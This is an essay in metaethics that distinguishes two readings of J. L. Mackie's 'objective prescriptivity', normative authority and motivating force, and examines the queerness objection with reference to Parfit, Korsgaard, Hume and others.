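# Normative authority and motivating force: two readings of objective prescriptivity

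## What objective prescriptivity means, and the two claims in it

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that moral facts would need to direct people's actions independently of anyone's desires or conventions. He called this feature objective prescriptivity, and argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that nothing has it. He thought that ordinary people and most of the great philosophers assume that the wrongness of cruelty is simply there in the nature of things. His queerness objection is that a fact of that kind would be so unlike anything else in the universe that nobody should believe in it. Moberger (2017), in *Not Just Errors*, traces the objection to Mackie's broadly scientific picture of the world, which allows for requirements that rest on someone's psychology or on a social practice, but no others.

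But "directing action" can mean two things. A moral fact might give every agent a reason to act, whether or not the agent cares, or it might motivate every agent who grasps it, whether or not there is any reason to act. Whether a clear-headed villain (or a very intelligent machine) could know exactly what morality requires and stay unmoved is a question about motives. It is a separate question whether the villain would be ignoring a reason against what he does.

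Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true, and true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Moral error theorists agree with realists that people who make moral judgements mean to state objective moral facts, much as eighteenth-century chemists meant to describe a real substance when they wrote about phlogiston, but they deny that there are any such facts. Error theory thus makes one claim about moral thought and another about the world, and a realist can attack either. Scholars disagree about how far Mackie fits the label. Moberger takes him to find the error in one strand of moral talk but not in another, while *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* presents him as believing that moral values do exist, though only as products of human concerns. On either reading, he denied that there are objectively prescriptive facts, which leaves the question of what such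 facts would be like.

### Reasons and motives

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moves anyone. A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent in fact acts. The two often coincide. When someone takes an umbrella because it is raining, the rain is both kinds of reason. They can differ even when a person does something worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Justification vs. Explanation* imagines a Lancelot who campaigns to save the rainforest because he hopes to impress Guinevere. The forest may well be worth saving, but its worth plays no part in why he campaigns. Not everything that explains behaviour is a motivating reason, either. Lack of sleep may explain why a man snaps at his friend, but it is not a consideration for which he snaps. Cases like this give some support to the distinction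 between motivating and explanatory reasons, which the encyclopedia's newer entry, *Reasons for Action: Justification, Motivation, Explanation*, says recent authors tend to draw.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit explained the difference with the example of a fire. In *Normativity* (2006), he counts someone's reason to jump from a burning building among the most obvious examples of a normative reason. In *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), he changes the facts around such a jump, using two cases from his earlier *Reasons and motivation* (1997). Suppose that a hotel guest can escape a fire only by jumping into the canal below. If there is no fire but the guest believes there is one, the guest has a motive for jumping but no normative reason to jump. (Jumping may still be rational, since Parfit holds that rationality depends on what a person believes, while reasons depend on the facts.) If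 the guest has failed to notice that the canal is frozen, the ice is a reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate the guest, who does not know about it.

Both cases involve ignorance or error, however, and hardly anyone supposes that a fact moves people who have never heard of it. The harder case is the guest who sees the flames, concludes "I should jump", and stays at the window. Parfit thinks this is possible because the guest must still decide to jump after reaching the conclusion, and an irrational guest may fail to. We can't safely infer much from this, since a terrified guest who stays put may still feel a strong pull towards the canal. The case shows fear defeating a known reason. An example of a known reason with no motive behind it would need a perfectly indifferent guest, and whether such indifference is possible in moral cases is a large part of the dispute.

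Philosophers distinguish hypothetical from categorical normative reasons. A hypothetical reason depends on the agent's desires or aims. For example, a traveller who wants to catch the noon train has a reason to leave now, but she loses that reason if she gives up the trip. A categorical reason is one that an agent has independently of its desires and aims. The hotel fire example does not settle whether categorical reasons exist. Parfit distinguishes desire-based theories, on which all reasons for acting come from what the agent wants or would want after informed deliberation, from value-based theories, on which they come from facts about what is worth achieving. Guests in burning hotels usually want to live, and their lives are usually worth living, so both kinds of theory give them a reason to jump. The theories disagree about a guest who does not care whether he survives and would not come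 to care however long he thought about it. Parfit believes that desire-based theories are mistaken, and that they are popular partly because they agree with value-based theories in so many cases.

### The two claims

With these terms in hand, the two readings of Mackie's phrase become a pair of conditionals.

The *authority claim* is that, necessarily, any agent who morally ought to do an act has a normative reason to do it, whatever the agent wants.

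The *motivation claim* is that, necessarily, whenever an agent grasps that it morally ought to do an act, this grasp moves the agent, at least somewhat, to do it.

In symbols:

Authority: □ ∀a ∀φ [ O(a, φ) → R(a, φ) ]

Motivation: □ ∀a ∀φ [ G(a, φ) → M(a, φ) ]

The box means "necessarily", and *a* stands for any agent and φ for any act. O(a, φ) means that *a* morally ought to do φ, and R(a, φ) means that *a* has a categorical reason to do φ. G(a, φ) means that *a* grasps that it morally ought to do φ, and M(a, φ) means that *a* has some motive for doing φ that comes from grasping this.

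Since both claims are universal, one counterexample is enough to refute either. The motivation claim must also hold necessarily. If all human beings happened to be raised in a way that made the thought of duty move them, that would leave open whether a differently made creature could grasp its duty and feel nothing. The claim also requires that the grasp of duty itself motivates. A woman who learns that her train leaves at noon will hurry, but only because she also wants to catch it. If knowledge of duty moved people only with the help of a separate wish to do what is right, the motivation claim would be false.

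Mackie's phrase "objective prescriptivity" requires the "ought" itself to hold whatever the agent wants, and the authority claim adds that a reason comes with it. Without that requirement, a philosopher could make the authority claim true by exempting people who lack suitable desires from morality. Parfit cites the American philosopher Gilbert Harman, who held that Hitler may not have acted wrongly, on the ground that morality may not apply to people who lack moral motivation. If moral requirements apply only to people who already have suitable desires, then everyone under such a requirement may well have a reason to comply, but this would not be objective prescriptivity, because the "ought" would still depend on desires.

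In another respect the claim is modest, since it requires only that there be *a* reason, which other reasons may outweigh. The pleasure of a cigarette is a perfectly good reason to smoke, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, even if the case against smoking is stronger. A bolder realist might hold that moral requirements always give sufficient reason, or always the strongest reason, but Mackie's worry arises without either of these claims.

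An error theorist can accept both claims, and Mackie needs at least one of them, because he uses them to describe what moral facts would be like before he denies that there are any. If it is impossible for anyone to be morally required to do anything, both formulas are trivially true, since nothing ever satisfies the "if". So the two claims are best read as saying that part of being morally required to do something is having a reason to do it, and that part of grasping that requirement is having a motive to do it.

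### A rule and its authority

"Authority" here means more than the existence of a rule, even a rule that applies to people who do not care about it. In chess, a bishop moves only diagonally, and this rule applies even to a child who is bored with the game. If she moves her bishop straight up the board, she has broken the rule, but whether she had any reason to follow it is a further question. The same is true of etiquette. A guest who eats with his fingers at a formal dinner breaks a rule of etiquette, whatever he wants, and he may still wonder why he should care.

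Finlay (2024), in *Beyond Normativity*, recounts how Philippa Foot showed moral philosophers in 1972 that the word "ought" does not isolate whatever is supposed to be special about morality, since etiquette, club rules and games have "oughts" too. Foot concluded that a moral judgement can be normative in this thin sense without giving anyone a reason to act. Philosophers now often call the thin sense "merely formal" normativity and contrast it with the "robust" or "authoritative" kind. An anthropologist could write down a society's moral code, which exists much as the rules of chess do, but would not learn by doing so whether anyone, inside or outside that society, has reason to follow it.

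The authority claim would be empty if "morally ought" simply meant "has most reason to". It has content because one can apparently describe what morality requires without settling whether there is reason to do it. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit allowed for senses of "ought" that imply no reasons. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, objects that Parfit also explains normativity in terms of reasons, so he must say either that these other "oughts" are not normative or that normativity requires only *apparent* reasons. Kiesewetter rejects both options.

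Finlay makes a more general complaint about the vocabulary. Every word that philosophers have used for the special sense ("value", "ought", "reason", and lately "normative") also has an ordinary use, so each attempt to say what authority is relies on another word with the same ambiguity. Parfit more or less concedes the point about his own definition, granting that to say a fact counts in favour of an act just means that it is a reason for it. He compares the concept of a reason with those of time and necessity, which nobody can explain in other terms either. That seems a fair answer to anyone who thinks that an undefinable concept must be confused. It helps less against Mackie, because he doubted that anything has this sort of authority, whereas hardly anyone doubts that some events come later than others.

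### What carries the motive, and how strong it is

The motivation claim comes in several versions, which differ partly in whether the motive is provided by the moral fact, knowledge of the fact, or the mere judgement, true or false. In a passage from his first book that Parfit examines, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel first says that the truth of a moral proposition guarantees a motive for acting on it, then adds in parentheses that mere belief might be enough. If the fact alone provides the motive, then either people have motives to do their duty even when they have no idea what it is, or, as with Harman's Hitler, the lack of a motive shows that there was no duty. If the judgement provides it, someone with badly mistaken moral beliefs will be motivated by them just as a saint is motivated by true ones. The explanation would then presumably lie in what it is to make a moral judgement,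 and need not involve moral facts.

Knowledge involves both of the other two carriers, the fact and the judgement. Anyone who knows that she ought to keep a promise judges that she ought to, and it is true that she ought to. So if either the fact or the judgement always brought a motive with it, knowledge would too, but the reverse does not hold. The version with "grasps" therefore makes the weakest claim of the three about what carries the motive, and is the hardest to refute by example. An amoralist, someone who appears to make moral judgements but is not moved by them at all, would be a direct counterexample to the version about judgement. He would count against the version about knowledge only if his judgements were also correct and amounted to knowledge.

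The motivation claim also varies in strength. Mackie sometimes has in mind an *overriding* motive. Moberger reads him as thinking that mere acquaintance with an objective value would ensure compliance and defeat every other source of motivation. The claim as stated above requires only *some* motive, which laziness or fear may outweigh. A *defeasible* connection is weaker still, because a motive normally follows but may be missing altogether when something interferes, such as severe depression. Nagel ended up near this position. He conceded that a judgement about what one has reason to do can fail to prompt any action or desire, and claimed only that the judgement is enough by itself to explain them when nothing interferes.

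Parfit points out that even this weak claim conflicts with the Humean theory of motivation, the widely held view that no belief moves an agent without a desire that the belief did not itself produce. On that theory, a moral belief is never enough by itself, even when nothing interferes. Another weak version makes the connection conditional on rationality. *The Argument from Queerness* describes ethical rationalists who accept that the link between value judgement and motive is causal and can fail, but who hold that an agent in whom it fails does not count as practically rational.

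The three versions run from strongest to weakest, because an overriding motive is also some motive, and a motive that is always present is also present when nothing interferes. People sometimes know that they should visit a sick relative but go to the beach instead. Their behavior refutes the overriding version but not the other two.

### Four combinations

Whether the authority claim and the motivation claim stand or fall together is a question that a grid can help with.

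| | Authority claim holds | Authority claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivation claim holds** | Plato's Form of the Good, as Mackie describes it | Moral facts that work like a siren song |
| **Motivation claim fails** | A realist's moral facts that give everyone reasons and may leave some people cold | A realist's moral facts that guarantee neither reasons nor motives |

In Plato's *Republic*, the Form of the Good is an eternal standard, outside the physical world, which philosophers come to know after long training. Mackie took it as the most vivid picture of what an objective value would have to be, because whoever knows it learns what to pursue and has an overriding motive to pursue it. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in a sentence that Parfit quotes, similarly describes an objective value as something "able both to tell you what to do and make you do it". These are two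 powers, even if people do not experience them as two. *Gripped by Authority* calls the felt authority of moral reasons "Janus-faced" because one side of the experience is feeling moved to act and the other is that the act seems justified. Perhaps that is why it is hard to imagine either power alone.

Without its power to move people, the Form would be the kind of moral fact that many realists believe in. Parfit describes realists who hold that an act's being right is always a reason for doing it and who do not make that reason depend on the agent's motivation. He himself holds that even if we don't care about what we ought to do, we should care. The British philosopher Bernard Williams asked what leverage such reasons would have on a fanatical Nazi. Parfit replies that Nazis can be acting wrongly even if the wrongness of their acts has no effect on them. A realist of this sort accepts the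 authority claim and rejects the motivation claim, apparently without contradiction.

Something can also motivate people without giving them a reason to act. In Greek legend, sailors who hear the sirens' song steer for the rocks, whatever they wanted before, because its pull defeats all their other motives. Yet the song is no reason to steer for the rocks. Odysseus understood this beforehand and had his crew tie him to the mast. When the singing started he strained at the ropes, but he had no more reason to steer for the rocks than before. If moral requirements worked like this, everyone who grasped one would feel drawn to comply, but no one would have any reason to. The motivation claim would then be true, even in its overriding version, and the authority claim would be false.

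Parfit makes the same point without the mythology when he criticizes W. D. Falk, who had explained obligation as a specially compelling motive that survives reflection on the facts. Suppose a man reflects as carefully as he can and still has an irresistible impulse to eat light bulbs or leap over a precipice. Parfit argues that, on Falk's account, reason would then require him to do it. Parfit also borrows from Williams a test for telling compulsion from requirement. If I say "I must keep my promise", meaning that morality requires it, and then give in to temptation, what I said still stands. But if I meant that I was incapable of letting my friend down, then letting her down shows that I was wrong. A sailor's "I must steer for the rocks" is a "must" of incapacity, so it would be false if he managed to hold his course.

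A defender of desire-based reasons might object that the song gives its hearers a desire, and so a reason. Even if it does, the siren keeps its place in the grid, because that reason would depend on what the hearer had come to want, and someone out of earshot would not have it. The authority claim is that a requirement gives a reason to everyone under it, including those who have never grasped it.

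The remaining option for a realist is to give up both claims. Parfit mentions some realists who think that the only reasons independent of desire concern the agent's own well-being, so that people who act wrongly may have no reason to act otherwise. If some of those people also know they are acting wrongly and feel no reluctance, both claims are false, though it can still be true, independently of what anyone thinks, that their acts are wrong. Townend (2020), in *Evaluative Realism and the Argument from Queerness*, reaches a similar position differently, by defending the view that moral facts are only ever about goodness and badness, and never about reasons or obligations. This view doesn't strictly contradict the authority claim, which applies only if someone has an obligation. But it too accepts moral facts that don't guarantee reasons.

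If the siren case and the realist who expects no guaranteed motives are both coherent, neither claim implies the other. Anyone who denies this has to find a hidden contradiction in one of the two cases, which requires a further premise tying reasons to motives. Williams, for example, supplied one.

### Two theses called internalism

His premise is called "internalism", but so are several other theses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts them by subject. Some philosophers hold that *facts* about a person's reasons or moral obligations depend on her motivation. Others hold that a person must be suitably motivated to count as *making* a normative or moral judgement. Two of these theses matter most for objective prescriptivity.

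Motivational internalism is the view that moral judgement is necessarily connected with motivation, and motivational externalism is its denial. Reasons internalism is the view that an agent has a reason only if sound deliberation could move that agent to act on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Internal vs. External* stresses, reasons internalism is a thesis about normative reasons, even though it mentions motivation. Motivational internalism, if true of all moral judgements, supports the motivation claim in Mackie's phrase. Reasons internalism threatens the authority claim, because it implies that an agent who could deliberate soundly for ever without coming to care about a moral requirement has no reason to obey it.

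One can hold either claim without the other. The usual example is expressivists, who explain normative judgements, including moral ones, as expressions of attitudes or plans. When an expressivist tells you that you have a reason to brush your teeth, her judgement is tied to her own motivation, but, as the encyclopedia notes, she can sensibly say it even if nothing in your motivation favours brushing. Readers therefore have to work out whether a sentence that begins "internalists believe" is about the motives of the person judging or the person being judged.

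Even careful writers confuse the two claims. In one passage, Korsgaard defines internalism as the view that whoever accepts a moral judgement must have a motive for acting on it. She then calls this view the more plausible one, since most people believe that the rightness of an act is a reason to do it. Her definition is about motives, but she supports it with the claim about authority. Parfit reports that the passage baffled him at first. He came to think that Korsgaard may regard normative reasons as states of the agent's will. "Reason" and "motive" would then differ in meaning but refer to the same thing. In that case her step from reasons to motives would be legitimate, but only for readers who already accept that theory of reasons.

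## Which of the two claims Mackie made

Mackie gives no settled definition of objective prescriptivity. In the first chapter of *Ethics* he describes the authority of objective values with at least six adjectives, which Moberger lists as "external", "intrinsic", "objective", "necessary", "categorical" and "absolute". Readers therefore have to work out what he meant from his descriptions of what such values would be like. The main descriptions appear below in page order, with the claim each supports.

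| Pages | What Mackie describes | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethics*, 23–24 | Plato's Forms, which tell people what to do and ensure that they do it | Both |
| *Ethics*, 27–29 | Categorical imperatives, which hold whatever the agent wants | Authority |
| *Ethics*, 40 | The Form of the Good, which gives a direction and an overriding motive | Both |
| *Ethics*, 40, just afterwards | Values that influence the will of anyone who knows them | Motivation |
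| *Ethics*, 59 | Requirements that exist "in the nature of things" | Authority |
| *Hume's Moral Theory*, 54–55 | Moral judgements that influence action by themselves | Motivation |

### Plato and the categorical imperative

The passage about Plato belongs to a reply to the English philosopher R. M. Hare, in a section of *Ethics* that a teaching website reprints as *Extract 8* (2017). Hare said that he did not understand what people meant by the objectivity of values. He imagined two worlds, one with values built into its fabric and one without, in which people go on caring about the same things, and he could see no difference between them. Mackie answers that in the first world something "backs up and validates" some of the things people care about, and in the second nothing does. That is a difference in authority, not in what people currently care about, which Hare has made the same in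 both worlds.

Mackie then adds a difference that does concern motives. If something in the world validated a concern, he says, people could acquire that concern "merely by finding something out". In the world without objective values, a person who came to care about something new would need some new passion or sentiment as well. So Mackie moves from authority to motivation without arguing for the move. He also claims less than the motivation claim requires, since he says only that a discovery *could* bring a new concern.

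The claim about Plato, on pages 23 and 24, is much stronger. Mackie says that knowledge of the Forms would "not merely" tell people what to do but would also "ensure that they do it", whatever their other inclinations, so he evidently counts two effects here. Plato was willing to give philosopher-kings unchecked power because their knowledge alone would impel them to promote justice.

Mackie also places Kant and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in this tradition. Kant held that pure reason can by itself be practical. Sidgwick called the findings of ethics "precepts", and happiness an end "absolutely prescribed by reason". Those phrases seem to describe only authority. If they are enough for Mackie's label to fit Sidgwick, then a value can be objectively prescriptive without moving anyone. But Sidgwick explained in *The Methods of Ethics* that by a precept of reason he meant something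 that gives rational beings an impulse to act, though only one impulse among others. So Sidgwick supports a pure authority reading less than Mackie's quotations suggest, but he does show that a philosopher can belong to Mackie's tradition without believing in an *overriding* motive.

Pages 27 to 29 are the best evidence for the authority reading. Mackie adopts Kant's distinction between hypothetical and categorical imperatives, and on his account a categorical imperative gives a categorical reason. On page 29 he says that his thesis is specifically that the categorical element in moral judgements is not objectively valid. The values he denies would be "action-directing absolutely" and would not depend on what the agent wants.

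Paul Grice, in a lecture reposted as *Grice e Juvalta* (2025), complains that the language here is "not wholly clear". "Action-directing" could mean directing as a signpost does, even if the driver ignores it, or as a steering wheel does, by turning the car. I think the contrast with hypothetical imperatives favours the signpost reading.

With a hypothetical imperative, whether the agent ought to act depends on a desire. A man who wants to get fit ought to exercise, but he may still stay on the sofa. With a categorical imperative, the "ought" no longer depends on what he wants, but he may still fail to act. In *Mackie’s Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, Kalf (2018) supports the same conclusion by citing page 65, where Mackie finds no error in "oughts" that rest on hypothetical imperatives.

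### The Form of the Good

The passage on page 40 comes in the middle of the queerness objection, so it matters more than the historical remarks. Selim Berker reproduces it at length in his Harvard teaching notes, *Lecture 2* (2018). Mackie writes that knowledge of the Form of the Good gives the knower "both a direction and an overriding motive". He offers this as a picture of what objective values "would have to be", so he can't be describing only something peculiar to Plato.

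He then says that anyone acquainted with an objective good would seek it, whatever they happened to desire, "just because the end has to-be-pursuedness somehow built into it". If "to-be-pursuedness" is simply the power to make people pursue something, this explanation is empty, like saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. If it means that people *ought* to pursue the end, the explanation has some content, since it says that those who recognise the good pursue it because it ought to be pursued. The second reading seems better, and on that reading Mackie uses the authority of the good to explain its power to motivate.

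Mackie gives two further examples. If there were objective principles of right and wrong, wrong acts would have "not-to-be-doneness" built into them. Or there might be relations of fitness between situations and actions, as the English philosopher Samuel Clarke believed, so that a situation would contain a "demand" for a certain act. Mackie mentions no motive in either case, and a demand can go unmet.

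But Mackie immediately returns to motives. Hume had argued that reason alone can never move the will, and Mackie imagines an objectivist replying that values are an exception, because anyone who knows them is automatically influenced by them. Hume would then have to raise the queerness objection, that things with this power would be unlike anything else we know of. The strangeness here lies entirely in the power to motivate. Anyone who treats the overriding motive on page 40 as a flourish about Plato would have to explain away this passage too.

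On page 59, by contrast, Mackie describes requirements that "simply are there", without being the requirements of any person or group, "even God". Moberger notes that Mackie therefore denies that divine commands would count as objective prescriptions. This denial is hard to square with the view that Mackie was interested only in motives. A god could make everyone who understood a command feel moved to obey it, but the command would still be the god's requirement and so not an objective prescription.

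Mackie's metaphors are harder to assign to either claim. On page 74 he compares a demand for payment to an "immaterial suction-pipe" and to an invisible hook fishing for the money, and an obligation to an invisible cord. These sound like forces, but they are not motives, since a suction-pipe would extract the money whether or not the debtor was inclined to pay. Moberger mentions the philosopher Richard Joyce's suggestion that such metaphors may be a symptom of nonsense in the idea of moral authority itself, which nobody can spell out without losing what made it seem compelling.

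### Parfit's charge

Three years later, in *Hume's Moral Theory* (1980), Mackie discussed a fuller version of Hume's argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral judgements by themselves influence action.
2. Reason by itself does not influence action.
3. So moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

On pages 54 and 55, which Parfit quotes, Mackie considers a realist who denies the first premise. This realist says that merely seeing that an act is right does not tend to make anyone do it, since the person "must also want to do whatever is right". Mackie replies that this saves the objectivity of moral distinctions "only by giving up their prescriptivity". He now requires only a tendency to act, which is a weaker motive than in 1977, but he says explicitly that the tendency must not come from a separate desire.

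Because Mackie believed that ordinary moral thought is committed to peculiar non-natural properties, Parfit would expect him to describe those properties as genuinely normative before denying that they exist. Some of Mackie's phrases seem normative, as when he says that a moral judgement "demands" some action. Yet in the passage about Hume he calls a judgement prescriptive only if it can influence us by itself. Parfit concludes that Mackie "takes normativity to be a kind of motivating force" even when describing the view he rejects.

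Parfit makes the same complaint about Wittgenstein, who said that an absolute good would be one that everybody, whatever their tastes, would necessarily bring about or feel guilty for not bringing about. Wittgenstein thought no state of affairs has this "coercive power of an absolute judge". Parfit answers that normativity could not be any kind of power, even the power of such a judge. If his charge against Mackie is right, the queerness objection does not apply to realists like Parfit, who never thought moral facts had a power of that kind.

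The passage from 1980 does not establish quite so much, however. Let P stand for "is objectively prescriptive", A for "gives everyone a reason" and M for "moves everyone who grasps it":

Parfit's reading: P ↔ M

Joint reading: P ↔ (A ∧ M)

What Mackie says in 1980: ¬M → ¬P

The last line follows from either of the others. If prescriptivity consists of authority and motivation together, a realist who gives up the motivation gives up prescriptivity, even while keeping the authority. Deciding between the two readings requires looking at what else Mackie says about the feature he denies.

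The same book contains some evidence against Parfit. Mackie says on pages 73 and 74, in a passage Berker quotes in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, that the fictitious features are those ascribed in the "categorical imperative" part of moral statements. Moberger reports that on page 156 Mackie hopes people will see through morality's "claim to absolute or objective authority". Mackie would be unlikely to state his conclusion in those terms if he thought of prescriptivity purely as a power to motivate.

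A narrower version of the charge still holds. A realist can deny that moral knowledge motivates by itself and still accept the authority claim, as Parfit does. Mackie's discussion of Hume leaves no room for this position, and he writes as if such a realist has nothing prescriptive left to defend.

### How other readers divide

Moberger treats independence from desires and conventions as a prominent theme in Mackie's account and puts the motivation claim in a footnote, where he says that objective values would be action-motivating "in addition to" guiding action. Putting motivation second fits the reply to Hare, where Mackie first says that objective values would validate people's concerns and then discusses how people might acquire those concerns. It fits page 40 less well, because Mackie seems to give the direction and the motive equal weight there.

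Other commentators take a firmer position. According to Berker, David Brink reads Mackie as appealing sometimes to a link with motives and sometimes to a link with reasons, while Richard Garner and Joyce read him as appealing only to a link with reasons. Berker's own teaching notes describe the motivation claim as "one natural interpretation" of the phrase.

Contributors to *A World without Values*, a 2010 collection on Mackie's error theory, disagree in much the same way, judging from Machuca's 2011 review. Michael Smith takes Mackie to mean that moral value would be absolutely required by reason, which is a claim about authority. Jamie Dreier takes him to mean that moral properties would have to account for a necessary connection between moral judgement and motivation. Dreier adds that Mackie was wrong to look for the strangeness in the properties rather than in the beliefs.

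Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's chapter in that collection, "Mackie's Internalisms", addresses the ambiguity. He distinguishes several kinds of internalism and asks which, if any, could make Mackie's argument work. According to Machuca, he settles on a form of motivational internalism that covers only first-person, present-tense moral thoughts that seem true to the person who has them.

Each restriction removes an easy counterexample. The thought that Brutus ought not to have stabbed Caesar gives nobody today anything to do, so it may unsurprisingly leave people unmoved. So may a moral thought that someone entertains but does not find convincing. And an error theorist can hardly require that the thoughts be true, rather than just *seem* true, since he thinks none of the relevant thoughts are true.

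This is some indirect support for the motivation reading. Sinnott-Armstrong is asking which premise would serve Mackie's purpose, and Mackie may have relied on one that serves it badly. If reasons that bind everyone turn out not to be strange, that would be a problem for Mackie's argument, but it would not show that he was talking about something else on page 29.

### Does it matter whether Mackie was an error theorist?

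The usual reconstruction of the queerness objection has two premises, that moral obligations could exist only if they were objectively prescriptive and that nothing is objectively prescriptive. Together they imply that there are no moral obligations. Berker and Moberger both doubt that Mackie held the first premise.

Part of their evidence is how carefully Mackie worded his conclusions. Berker counts forty-six places in the chapter where Mackie denies that there are objective values, fourteen where he denies that there are objective moral values, and none where he says that there are no moral values. Mackie also spends the second half of *Ethics* defending particular moral views. This is bizarre on the usual reading, and Gilbert Harman joked that it was like disproving God's existence and then asking whether He was wise and loving. But if Mackie thought that people make morality out of their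 own concerns, it is not odd that he went on to recommend a particular morality.

Lossau, in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, thinks the evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. He reads Mackie as staying neutral on whether anyone can make a moral judgement without presupposing objective value, because Mackie's argument does not require him to decide.

None of this settles whether objective prescriptivity is a matter of reasons or of motives. Whatever Mackie thought about the rest of morality, he denied objective prescriptivity, and we still have to work out what he meant by it.

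The dispute affects how widely Mackie would have applied the two claims. The authority claim covers every moral "ought". But if Berker is right, Mackie presumably would not have said that moral requirements resting on human concerns give a reason to someone who shares none of those concerns. He would then have rejected the authority claim as a general truth about morality and held only that *objective* moral requirements, if there were any, would give everyone a reason. The motivation claim needs the same restriction.

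A reading of this kind also has to explain what hold morality still has on people if there are no objective requirements. In *Reinventing Ethics*, Ridge builds on Moberger's interpretation and regards this as a serious challenge, but argues that Mackie can meet it with the help of his assumptions about rationality.

### Two claims and an undefended step

Mackie asserted both claims about objective values. He twice says that the Forms would do two things, and on page 40 he names them separately, so at least in 1977 he did not simply mistake one for the other. Authority is the more central of the two. He singles it out in his most exact statement of his thesis, on page 29, and on page 59 he describes objective requirements without mentioning motives.

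He also seems to have inferred motivation from authority. In the reply to Hare, he says that if something validated a concern, people could acquire that concern by making a discovery. On page 40, he describes people as pursuing the good because it is to be pursued. The inference would also explain the 1980 passage. If Mackie assumed that real authority would move anyone who recognised it, he would naturally conclude that a realist who gives up the motive also gives up the authority. Confusing authority with motive would explain that passage equally well, but not why he had distinguished the direction from the motive three years earlier.

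Mackie never supplies the further premise that would connect reasons to motives. Without it, an argument that no fact could guarantee a motive does not bear on the claim about normative authority.

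## The queerness objection to facts that motivate

As an argument about motives alone, the queerness objection runs roughly as follows:

1. If there were objective moral facts, knowing that one morally ought to do something would move anyone to do it, whatever that person desired.
2. Nothing else known to us moves people in this way.
3. So objective moral facts would be utterly unlike anything else known to us.
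4. We should not believe in things so unlike everything else unless we need them to explain something.
5. We do not need objective moral facts to explain anything.
6. So we should not believe in objective moral facts.

Even if everyone wanted to do what is right, that would not make the first premise true. In the passage about the Form of the Good, which the revision site Philosophy A Level reprints, Mackie says the motive cannot come from "any contingent fact" about people's desires.

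The later steps matter because strangeness alone proves little. Morton and Sampson (2014), in *Parsimony and the Argument from Queerness*, imagine adding one physical object to a world that has none. This would introduce a fundamentally new type of thing, but nobody concludes from this that physical objects don't exist. Townend therefore treats strangeness as half of an argument. The other half is a debunking account, which explains people's moral thoughts and feelings without mentioning moral facts. Someone who hears eerie noises at night might blame a ghost, but a ghost would conflict with much of physics, and pests and a lively imagination explain the noises well enough. An objection to normative authority also needs a debunking account, so the motivational version differs only in its first two premises.

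### Where the Humean theory comes in

The melting point of steel matters to a welder but not to a florist. Townend supports the second premise by arguing that the facts science discovers move people only when they bear on something people already want, whereas nobody who knew one of Mackie's moral facts could be indifferent to it. This is decent evidence that a power to move people whatever they already want would be unusual. But a believer in motivating facts will reply that looking only at other facts leaves out the ones in dispute.

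The Humean theory of motivation seems to give the objection a firmer basis. If beliefs never motivate without an independent desire, and if whoever knows something also believes it, then no knowledge can move anyone by itself. It follows that nobody can know a moral fact that would move everyone who knew it.

This argument proves more than Mackie wanted, because it shows that the power to motivate is impossible, which makes it pointless to add that such a power would also be strange. But its conclusion is about knowledge, so in that respect it proves less than he wanted. Townend observes, about a related argument, that moral facts could exist even if they were completely unknowable.

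The queerness objection may also be circular. Mackie thought Hume would need it to defend his view of reason and the will, but the Humean theory may itself be the reason for thinking motivating facts queer. The philosopher Lee Shepski sees no way to show that these facts are queer without begging the question against people who reject the Humean theory. He adds that if the theory itself depends on a queerness argument, that counts against the theory.

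Shepski's charge is fair against anyone whose only evidence for the Humean theory is that exceptions to it would be odd. But according to *Are all normative judgements desire-like?*, the best argument for the theory is its economy, since it could explain all human behaviour with just two kinds of mental state, desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them. For example, a woman walks to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes there is some in the cupboard. The argument from economy doesn't depend on any claim about moral facts, so it isn't circular.

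But it supports only the claim that nothing except desires can motivate, which leaves open whether some beliefs *are* desires. Perhaps believing that I ought to go to Sweden is one way of wanting to go. A realist who says this can accept that only desires motivate and still hold that a belief can motivate by itself. To rule this out, a Humean must add that no state of mind can be both a belief and a desire. Michael Smith argues for this further claim, which the same paper calls dubious. So the objector can avoid begging the question, but only by defending a disputed part of the Humean theory.

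Townend offers the objector an easier reply. He thinks Shepski expects the strange feature to rule out moral facts by itself, when it only has to give us a reason to prefer a simpler explanation if there is one. On this view the objector can leave the Humean theory aside. The survey of other facts is enough to show that motivating facts would be an addition we have reason to avoid, and the debunking account then has to show that we can do without them.

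Mackie has his own reason to be careful with Hume's premises, because they are usually combined to support a different theory from his. If moral judgements move people by themselves, and no belief does, then moral judgements are not beliefs, which is the view called non-cognitivism. Eggers (2015), in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, describes this motivation argument as widely considered the most powerful one for non-cognitivism. As an error theorist, Mackie needs moral judgements to be beliefs, because he says that they are false. He should therefore locate the special power to motivate in moral facts, or in knowledge of them, rather than in ordinary moral judgement.

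### The false-belief test

Ordinary judgement, however, seems to be what motivates people. Suppose that four cousins have an aunt in hospital. Ann promised to visit her on Sunday and remembers promising. Beth made no promise but is convinced that she did. Carol promised but has forgotten. Dora neither promised nor thinks she did. Suppose also that only a promise would make the visit a duty, and that none of the four would go for any other reason.

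| | Believes that she ought to visit | Has no such belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Ought to visit** | Ann sets out | Carol stays at home |
| **Has no duty to visit** | Beth sets out | Dora stays at home |

The motive matches the belief in all four cases but matches the fact in only two. Beth also seems no less strongly moved than Ann. Beth's mistake is about a promise, but mistakes about morality itself motivate people in the same way. A duellist who thought honour required him to answer an insult with pistols might risk his life, though nothing required him to duel.

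Carol poses no problem for a realist. The philosopher John McDowell says that a defender of objective values does not need the "crazy idea" that values affect the desires of someone who is blind to them. Beth is a harder case. If the moral fact contributed something to Ann's motive, we would expect Ann to have a motive that Beth lacks, or at least a stronger one. In both of them, the motive seems to come from the judgement. If so, any strangeness belongs to moral beliefs, whose existence, as Townend says, nobody ever doubted.

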